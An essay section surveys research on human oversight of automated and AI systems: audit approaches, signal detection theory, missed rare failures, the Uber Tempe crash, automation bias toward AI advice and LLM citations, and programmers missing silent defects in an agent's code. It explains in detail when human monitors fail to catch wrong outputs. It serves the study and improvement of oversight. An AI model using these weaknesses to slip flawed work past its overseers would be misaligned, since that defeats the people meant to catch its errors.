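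Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws specify too little about the quality of oversight. She wants deployers to assess continuously whether human control works, and she warns of "compliance washing", in which an organisation puts following the rules ahead of protecting people. Her criteria for overseers include competence, knowledge and moral character. Character is awkward to add to an organisation's duties, because an employer that selects for it may be tempted to blame a later failure on having hired the wrong person.

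### Testing whether oversight works

If organisations must show that oversight works, somebody has to decide what counts as evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches.

An auditor using a checklist confirms that certain arrangements exist, such as a stop button and training for the overseer on the system's limits. This is cheap and quick, and it would catch an employer who had provided no training. But it can miss the failure that matters most, because a trained overseer with a working stop button may still not notice when to press it. Langer and colleagues add that no checklist can be complete, since one could always ask for more detail about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift.

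In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This measures whether oversight is effective, which Article 14 is meant to ensure. But the test requires money and expertise in studying people, which small companies may not have. A result from one workplace may also not hold in another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes.

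Such a test takes especially long when errors are rare. If one in every 1,000 of the benefits program's refusals is wrong, researchers would have to watch about 20,000 reviews to see 20 errors. At 120 files a day, that would take one officer 167 working days. Researchers can instead plant 20 errors in one week's files, but the officer then meets errors far more often than in ordinary work and may be more alert. The result would also be imprecise. An officer who caught 18 of the 20 errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, at the 95% confidence level.

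Both approaches are hard to apply when people disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring program whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the program selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's promise, but the employer may reasonably think a difference of one person is fair. A tester could not say whether an overseer who let this pass had missed an error.

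Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. It would be safer to choose which systems need an empirical test based on the harm they could cause, whatever the checklist result.

A financial guarantee could be another kind of evidence. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) models a provider that promises to pay if its oversight fails. He assumes that nobody can tell from a system's output whether capable people oversee it, and that only such a promise can prove that they do. If a client loses €100,000 and could prove the failure in court half the time, the promise must be worth €200,000 to cover the loss on average. In the model, courts enforce a payment larger than the actual loss only if they accept that keeping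 human oversight capable is a legitimate interest. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has accepted this. His assumption that only a promise can prove capability seems too strong, because an organisation can plant errors and count how many its staff catch.

### The data protection supervisor's checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, lists planted errors among its measures. It is a self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal compliance tool. Many of its items concern authority, documentation or appeals. The items below are the most relevant to whether an overseer notices a failure.

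| Item on the checklist | How it bears on noticing | What a tick leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators for oversight, such as the error-detection rate | Measures noticing itself | How high the rate should be |
| Regular planted anomalies, with accuracy and speed recorded | Supplies known errors against which to measure detection | Whether real failures resemble the planted ones |
| Average reaction time | Measures how quickly operators respond | Whether they respond correctly |
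| A maximum workload per shift, and no other tasks during oversight | Gives operators time to look | Whether the maximum is low enough |
| Rotation between tasks | Counters habituation | Whether operators stay long enough to learn what is normal |
| Periodic tests of operators' decisions without the system | Checks that they can still judge a case themselves | Whether they use that judgement once they have seen the system's answer |

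Measuring detection clearly improves on the 2020 assessment list, but the EDPS sets no minimum rate. An agency whose officers caught 30% of planted errors could still tick the box for measuring detection. Its managers would at least see the figure, because the checklist has them receive regular reports.

Some of the other measures are easy to misread. The EDPS suggests recording how often operators override the system, but ten overrides in 1,000 decisions could mean that operators caught all ten errors or only ten out of 100. It also suggests auditing a sample of past decisions, for example 10%. If 10,000 refusals include ten wrongful ones that nobody caught, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 35% chance of including none of the ten.

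Under the checklist, failures should also lead to a search for root causes, "not scapegoating", and operators should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. When the system changes, the organisation should reconsider its oversight arrangements, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

The EDPS adds that an organisation should not put into production a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. This addresses Green's concern that overseers could be used to excuse a bad system. The systems in use should then seldom fail, so their overseers may see more planted errors than real ones.

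## Whether attention holds when failures are rare

Even a diligent, well-trained overseer can miss a failure when failures are rare. The benefits officer may stop opening payslips because hundreds of correct refusals have made it seem pointless. Or the officer may open the payslip, notice that the income looks odd, and still let the refusal stand, because odd-looking files have nearly always turned out to be in order. Psychologists have studied both problems since the 1940s. They describe the second using signal detection theory, which treats noticing a failure as a decision under uncertainty.

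### Hits, misses and false alarms

Intervening is a hit if the output is faulty and a false alarm if it is sound. Letting the output pass is a miss if it is faulty and a correct rejection if it is sound.

The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, because a correct refusal may involve a strange payslip and a wrongful one may look routine. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the overseer intervenes. An officer can lower the criterion, and so reverse more refusals, without getting any better at telling wrongful refusals from correct ones.

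Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are faulty, and the overseer has a sensitivity of 2. This means that faulty outputs score 2 on average and sound ones score 0. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An overseer with a neutral criterion intervenes when an output scores above 1, halfway between the two averages. About 84% of faulty outputs do, so the overseer catches about 8 of the 10. But about 16% of sound outputs do too, which leads to about 1,585 needless interventions, so only about one intervention in 190 is justified. If the overseer raises the criterion until just 1% of sound outputs cause a false alarm, needless interventions fall to about 100, but the overseer catches only about 4 of the faulty outputs.

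The better criterion depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of outputs that really are faulty. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the overseer's impression would be if the output were faulty than if it were sound. Multiplying it by *p*/(1 − *p*) gives the odds that this output is faulty. Intervening is worthwhile when those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a needless intervention. The overseer should therefore intervene when

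likelihood ratio > (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a needless intervention)/(cost of a miss).

With 10 failures in 10,000 outputs, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 999. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the evidence must be 999 times as probable under a fault as under normal operation. Fewer than 1% of the faulty outputs in the example look that suspicious.

| Cost of a miss, in needless interventions | Best criterion | Failures caught, out of 10 | Needless interventions |
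|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 70 | 2.33 | 3.7 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.15 | 4.4 | 157 |
| 999 | 1.00 | 8.4 | 1,585 |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless intervention, leaving the system alone results in 1,000 units of harm, and the best possible overseer reduces this only to about 717. An overseer with the neutral criterion, who catches eight failures in ten, makes things worse, raising the harm to about 1,744. An organisation therefore learns little about the quality of oversight from a detection rate unless it also counts needless interventions.

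The formula also explains why rare failures make people less likely to intervene, and why this is partly reasonable. As *p* falls, the evidence needed to justify an intervention rises. But overseers may weigh the consequences for themselves instead of those for the people affected. If an officer faces an awkward talk with a manager for reversing a correct refusal, and nothing for missing a wrongful one, the officer's criterion will be far too high from the claimant's point of view.

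Urging overseers to be more suspicious only lowers the criterion. Better information can raise sensitivity, which helps reduce both misses and false alarms. If an overseer kept false alarms at 1%, raising sensitivity from 2 to 3 would let them catch seven or eight of the ten failures instead of four.

### Watching for rare signals

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint signals late in their watch. In his clock test, a pointer moved around a blank dial one small step per second, and volunteers had to report when it jumped two steps at once. It did this 12 times per half hour, or once in 150 movements. Over a two-hour watch, the volunteers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge based her half-hour limit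 on Mackworth's work, but his volunteers still caught over 70% of the double jumps at the end of the watch, so her limit seems too strict.

Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that the older vigilance experiments used brief signals, like the double jump, while people who screen medical images can look until they choose to move on. A benefits decision likewise stays on the screen. Wolfe and his colleagues had tested whether people still miss rare targets when they can look for as long as they like. In their 2005 experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

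The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case as a test. The cases were added so slowly that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 test cases in one laboratory session, so half of the images they saw showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, compared with 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

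Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. They argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), which would fit a stricter criterion, but this difference could be due to chance. A rough calculation from these rates gives a sensitivity of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may have been slightly worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic, as well as more reluctant to report them.

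Later experiments mostly support the criterion explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the most extreme results, which can happen when journals prefer striking findings. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Most of the experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%, although a good deal of human oversight involves failures that rare.

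The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which rarity made people stricter only if they received feedback. They conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the problem for workplaces without it. The motorway driver gets such feedback, since each uneventful kilometre confirms that there was no need to brake. The benefits officer seldom learns whether a refusal was right, and so may be less affected. But radiologists don't find out straight away whether they read a mammogram correctly either, and they still missed more cancers in the clinic.

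Without feedback, people can even become more suspicious. In some sorting tasks, as examples of a category became rarer, people began to include borderline cases in it. Caruso and colleagues report that this has not happened reliably in visual search. If it happened in the benefits office, an officer might start finding fault with correct refusals as the program improved.

A more hopeful explanation of the misses comes from Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They found that many people had seen the rare target but answered "absent" too quickly out of habit, and often corrected their last answer when they could. An undo button would then be a good remedy for the benefits officer. Hasty answers cannot be the whole explanation, though, because making people wait before they answer does not eliminate the effect, according to Becker, Rodriguez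 and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 people as they searched for rare letters. In the ordinary condition, people missed 32% of the targets. In more than half of these misses, they never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked straight at it but did not report it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting thoughts in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people who searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials. A stricter criterion alone therefore does not explain all the misses, because some happen when people do not look or do not take in what they see.

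### Complacency and other work

Overseers often have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how this affects their monitoring. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

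After about 20 minutes under automation, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as the first experimental evidence that complacency, or checking a machine less often than its failure rate warrants, has measurable consequences. Some of the constant routines were unreliable, so people had apparently grown used to consistent performance even when it was poor. The result therefore only partly supports Endsley's claim that people monitor automation less well as it improves.

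When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the machine was. This seems to contradict the clock test, where detection fell even though monitoring was also the only task. The malfunctions may have been easier to see than the clock's double jump, and each session lasted only a quarter as long as Mackworth's watch. For the benefits office, the finding supports the item on the EDPS's checklist that forbids other tasks during oversight. An officer who also answers the telephone has a reason to trust the program for a while, and may trust it more often if nothing goes wrong.

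Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects both beginners and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. They argue that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people distribute their attention, so a person can become complacent about one task because they are attending carefully to another.

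Complacency may also depend on which part of the work a machine takes over. In their 2014 analysis of 18 studies behind the lumberjack effect, Onnasch and her co-authors found that people were most likely to cope badly with failures when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. If this is right, a benefits program that lists a claimant's payments should leave the officer more alert than one that drafts the refusal, because the officer still has to reach a decision from the list.

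It is still unknown whether the effect holds for expert operators, because the computer support in Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear plant simulator never failed. Settling the dispute would require a study in which the automation itself fails without warning while experienced crews work in a realistic control room.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber crash of March 2018 shows what can happen when someone watches reliable automation on a public road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the impact from the car's own records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a test car on an 18-kilometre city loop that Uber's fleet had already driven about 50,000 times. The operator had completed the loop 73 times in automated mode. Uber had trained her for three weeks,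 including on how to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks. She had no disciplinary record and had earned an award for her work a few months before the crash.

Her instructions were to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, but her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. At about 70 km/h, the car would have covered roughly half a kilometre in that time.

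At 9:58 pm, a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", an unknown object | Kept looking down |
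| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would stay in the next lane | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Found an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back from braking for one second and gave no alert | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually | Had her eyes on the road |
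| 0.02 | Gave up control when she took the wheel | Started to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 63 km/h and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had detected an object more than five seconds before the impact, but it never recognised a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid emergency braking for false alarms. In signal detection terms, the company had chosen a strict criterion for the car and relied on the operator to catch what the car missed, but had not designed the car to alert her when it was delaying braking.

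The NTSB then asked what an attentive driver could have done. The car was coming out of a bend, so even a careful driver might not have seen the woman until 3.9 seconds before the impact. Braking as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Depending on when the driver first saw the woman, there would have been two to four seconds to notice her and react. Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB concluded that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road.

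Earlier on the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. The show was streaming then too. She could respond promptly to an alert, but she missed a failure that she would have had to notice without one.

The operator's inattention more likely came from learning, over many uneventful trips, that she could get away with not watching than from the vigilance decrement. The show was already playing when the car reached the public road, so her attention had not worn out over a long watch. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against it.

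She was not the only operator to use a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, even though it seldom checked the videos from the cameras inside its cars and usually did so only after somebody had reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second person who sat beside the driver in its test cars and recorded unusual events. That person could also have watched the road, and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

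### What reduces the number of misses

After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB saw this as a start but gives no figures on how well it works. In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Only seven of those glances lasted three seconds or longer, so a chime set at three seconds would not have sounded for the other 16. It would have sounded during her final glance, about three seconds before the impact, leaving her about one second to look up, see the woman and start braking hard. The system might have helped more by stopping her from watching television at all.

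In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track, then put a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Cameras can show where drivers are looking but not what they expect to happen, so attention monitoring seems to prevent misplaced trust much less well than it prevents looking away.

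Planted failures are meant to change what people expect. Becker and colleagues added extra trials that always contained a target to a search task, and told people afterwards where the target had been. In the eye-tracking experiment, people found 75.6% of the real targets, up from 68.0%, without raising more false alarms. They looked sooner at items that resembled the planted targets, but did not inspect more items. Further tests suggested that the planted trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback was not essential.

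A quarter of all the trials were planted. At that rate, an officer who reviews 120 files a day would spend time on 30 invented ones. The benefit was also limited to the kind of target planted. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two kinds of target but planted only one, detection of the other did not improve. An office that planted only back-pay errors could therefore expect its officers to get better at finding those errors, but not at finding, say, a wrongly recorded number of children. False alarms may also be a bigger problem outside the laboratory than these results suggest, because the participants searched for plain letters, which almost nobody mistakes for one another. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection,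 and they also increased false alarms.

Misleading feedback can have a similar effect. In a simulated mammography task that Caruso and colleagues cite, feedback that exaggerated missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. An employer could similarly exaggerate the failures that overseers miss, but staff who discovered the deception might stop believing honest feedback too.

Another approach is to give the person the work back from time to time. The benefits officer, for example, could decide the first few claims each morning without seeing the program's answer. Researchers call it adaptive automation when a task can move between person and machine like this. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while limiting its costs. In a 1996 flight-simulator experiment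 by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who took over the monitored task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a session detected more failures after the automation resumed. That is encouraging, but the sessions were short, so an office would need to find out how long the benefit lasts.

Shorter watches reduce the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely prevented the fall in detection, though this doubles the number of people needed. Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a break after at most four and a half. It later cut the limit to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Neither limit would have made a difference in Tempe, because the crash happened 39 minutes after the car reached the public road.

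According to Becker and colleagues, some experiments found that having two people do the same search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, and others found that it did not. This matters for biometric identification, where Article 14 relies on two people confirming each match.

With an alarm, a person no longer has to watch for whatever the alarm can detect. Uber had switched off the collision warning and automatic brakes built into the car that crashed in Tempe, and Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with both active. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact. Even if the driver had done nothing, the brakes would have prevented 17 of the 20 collisions and reduced the speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, but the NTSB also cites a British track test in which a standard car of the same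 model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Rare failures are a problem for alarms as well as for people, because most alarms can then be false. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of failures and goes off falsely for 1% of correct outputs. Among 10,000 outputs with 10 failures, it will go off about 110 times, but only about 10 of those alarms will be real. People quickly learn how often alarms are real. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be real. An overseer who did that here would respond to about one alarm in eleven. If they couldn't tell which alarms were real, they would catch about one of the ten failures.

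False alarms do much less damage when the overseer has time to check them. At ten minutes per file, the benefits officer could examine all 110 flagged refusals in about 18 hours and would find nearly all the wrongful refusals. Checking all 10,000 would take almost 1,700 hours. A driver has to respond to each alarm within seconds, so a car needs a far lower rate of false alarms for its warnings to be useful. Uber later stopped delaying its emergency braking and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing its cars at no more than 40 km/h.

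## Whether the person can tell that an output is wrong

An overseer may examine an output carefully and still have no reason to doubt it. Suppose the benefits officer reads every line of the payslip and sees the three months of overdue wages, but doesn't know that the rules spread back pay over the months it covers. The refusal will then look right to the officer. Shorter shifts would keep the officer alert but wouldn't teach them the rule.

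*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing something the system did not flag is an error of omission. The officer commits an error of commission by signing the wrongful refusal. If the program also fails to mention that the claimant qualifies for a disability supplement, and the officer doesn't think of it either, that is an error of omission. The officer has fewer clues to the second error, because everything on the screen may be correct.

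The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice. They may overlook the cues that signal an error, or they may consider the system's judgement better than their own. Overlooking a cue is largely a matter of attention, but people who defer to the system may have seen the cue and dismissed it.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that appeared to be from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

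| Experience of the radiologist | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so they do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Some of the gap may come from right suggestions improving the grades. A wrong grade also does not always mean a missed cancer.

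The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice. The high error rate makes it hard to apply the result to a hospital, where it is unclear whether radiologists would do better or worse. Nearly one suggestion in three was wrong, so the radiologists had more chances to become suspicious than they would with a reliable product.

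Experts did better in a 2025 study of brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, but the result makes sense because the AI marks a particular spot, and an expert can look at it and recognise a harmless variation.

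When an AI misses something, the expert has no marked spot to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. The readers also looked at these cases less. Attention and judgement are therefore hard to separate completely, because someone who believes there is nothing to find will search less thoroughly.

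### Clinicians choosing antidepressants

An explanation might give people grounds to doubt an output. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested this on 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each chose antidepressants in 17 scenarios with invented patients. Five had no recommendation, and the other 12 had one that seemed to come from a machine-learning model. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Some recommendations came with no explanation and some with an empty one, while others listed the features of the patient's history behind the prediction or gave experts' rules of thumb for prescribing.

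Five experts had scored each drug for each patient from 0 (a poor choice) to 1 (the best choice). The clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.384 with a right one and 0.299 with a wrong one. The drop with wrong recommendations was statistically significant, but the improvement with right ones was not. Following every recommendation would have scored 0.667, so the clinicians scored much lower than they could have because they rejected good advice, and they still followed some bad advice.

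The participants' confidence was nearly the same whether they received no recommendation (3.67 out of 5), a right one (3.65) or a wrong one (3.62). A hospital could not have used their confidence ratings to find the decisions that needed review.

The low score without recommendations suggests that the task itself was part of the problem. Prescribing for depression involves a lot of trial and error, and the clinicians often disagreed with the experts even without a model's recommendations. People who are unsure of the right answer are less able to tell when an output is wrong.

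### Professionals choosing whom to hire and whom to lend to

The experiment with 1,400 professionals that the EDPS cites came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to study whether human overseers prevent an AI system from discriminating (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

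Earlier, 528 members of the public had acted as the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more. One group decided alone, one had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and one from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

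The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and against Italian applicants.

Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not obeying it blindly. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. In signal detection terms, they had a low tendency to accept advice and little sensitivity to which advice deserved acceptance. An employer who urged them to be more sceptical would have lowered that tendency further without improving their sensitivity.

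The screen showed how each applicant's gender and nationality affected the grade, so participants could see the discrimination, but they had no rule for acting on it. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants asked for more guidance on when to override the system and said that without feedback they couldn't judge how the final decisions had turned out. The finding that they put their company's interests before fairness also comes from these conversations, not from the choices of all 1,411 participants.

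EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right for a professional who sees one pair of applicants at a time and has no agreed standard of fairness. An overseer with a clear instruction, such as to disregard any grade for gender, might do better.

### Trials with language models

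The simulated systems in the older experiments gave a grade or the name of a drug. A language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer, which might make the error harder to spot.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

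The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than that. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease, first alone and then with a model that cites its sources. The physicians saw the model's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

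The benefit came with a new kind of mistake. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably recognise when this was the case.

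Their deference was reasonable. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so a physician who had always copied it would have been right more often than the physicians who used their judgement. But organisations appoint overseers to catch the other 12.5%, and the sources were of little help in spotting those errors. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, the model got about 24 of the questions wrong, and for about 11 of those, a majority of the raters thought that a source supported the wrong answer.

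The estimates of how often physicians resisted wrong answers are imprecise because they come from few decisions. Good and bad citations also weren't assigned at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have differed from the others in other ways.

In real clinics the problem may be smaller. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that found no detectable difference between physicians' notes written with the chatbot's help and those written without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence of how physicians respond to a wrong output, because the trial did not plant errors in the chatbot's work.

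### Why programmers' checks missed silent failures

A computer program is easier to check than a diagnosis, because anyone can run it. Even so, the 36 people in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues corrected only 28 of 71 silent failures. The researchers recorded the participants' messages, tests, edits, eye movements and heart rates to find out where the checking failed.

They distinguish three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work, which the researchers measured by asking them to rate their confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do, such as reading the code, running tests and questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect. Participants showed a good deal of behavioural oversight, including in many cases where the defect survived.

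Each participant did six short Python tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it had a silent failure, and in two it had a failure that the automatic checks exposed. One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, some of which had been refunded or cancelled. The faulty code ignored refunds, so if a member paid €50 and got €50 back, it would have returned a balance of €50 instead of zero.

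Running the example supplied with the task would not reveal the fault, and neither would a sensible test of cancelled charges, because the code handled those correctly. The participant had to think to test a refund and know what the answer should be, or spot the fault by reading the code.

| How far the participant got | Silent failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory automatic check alone | 6 |
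| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its work | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the study required, so laziness explains few of the misses. The main difficulty was thinking of the right test. Participants were fairly good at seeing that an output was wrong once they had something to compare it with. Of the 35 attempts in which a relevant test produced evidence of the defect, 30 led to recognition.

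This also helps explain their misplaced confidence. One participant reasoned that the solution was correct because the tests and the automatic check had passed. But every silent failure passed the check, as did correct code, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have made a silent failure seem any less likely. Participants knew that the check was limited, but not that about half of the solutions that first passed it were faulty.

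In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 when participants had fixed the silent failure and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Participants could not notice that a test was missing if they had never thought of it.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But a rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people call themselves thorough more readily than others do, so a manager could not use such ratings to find the most careful officer in the benefits office.

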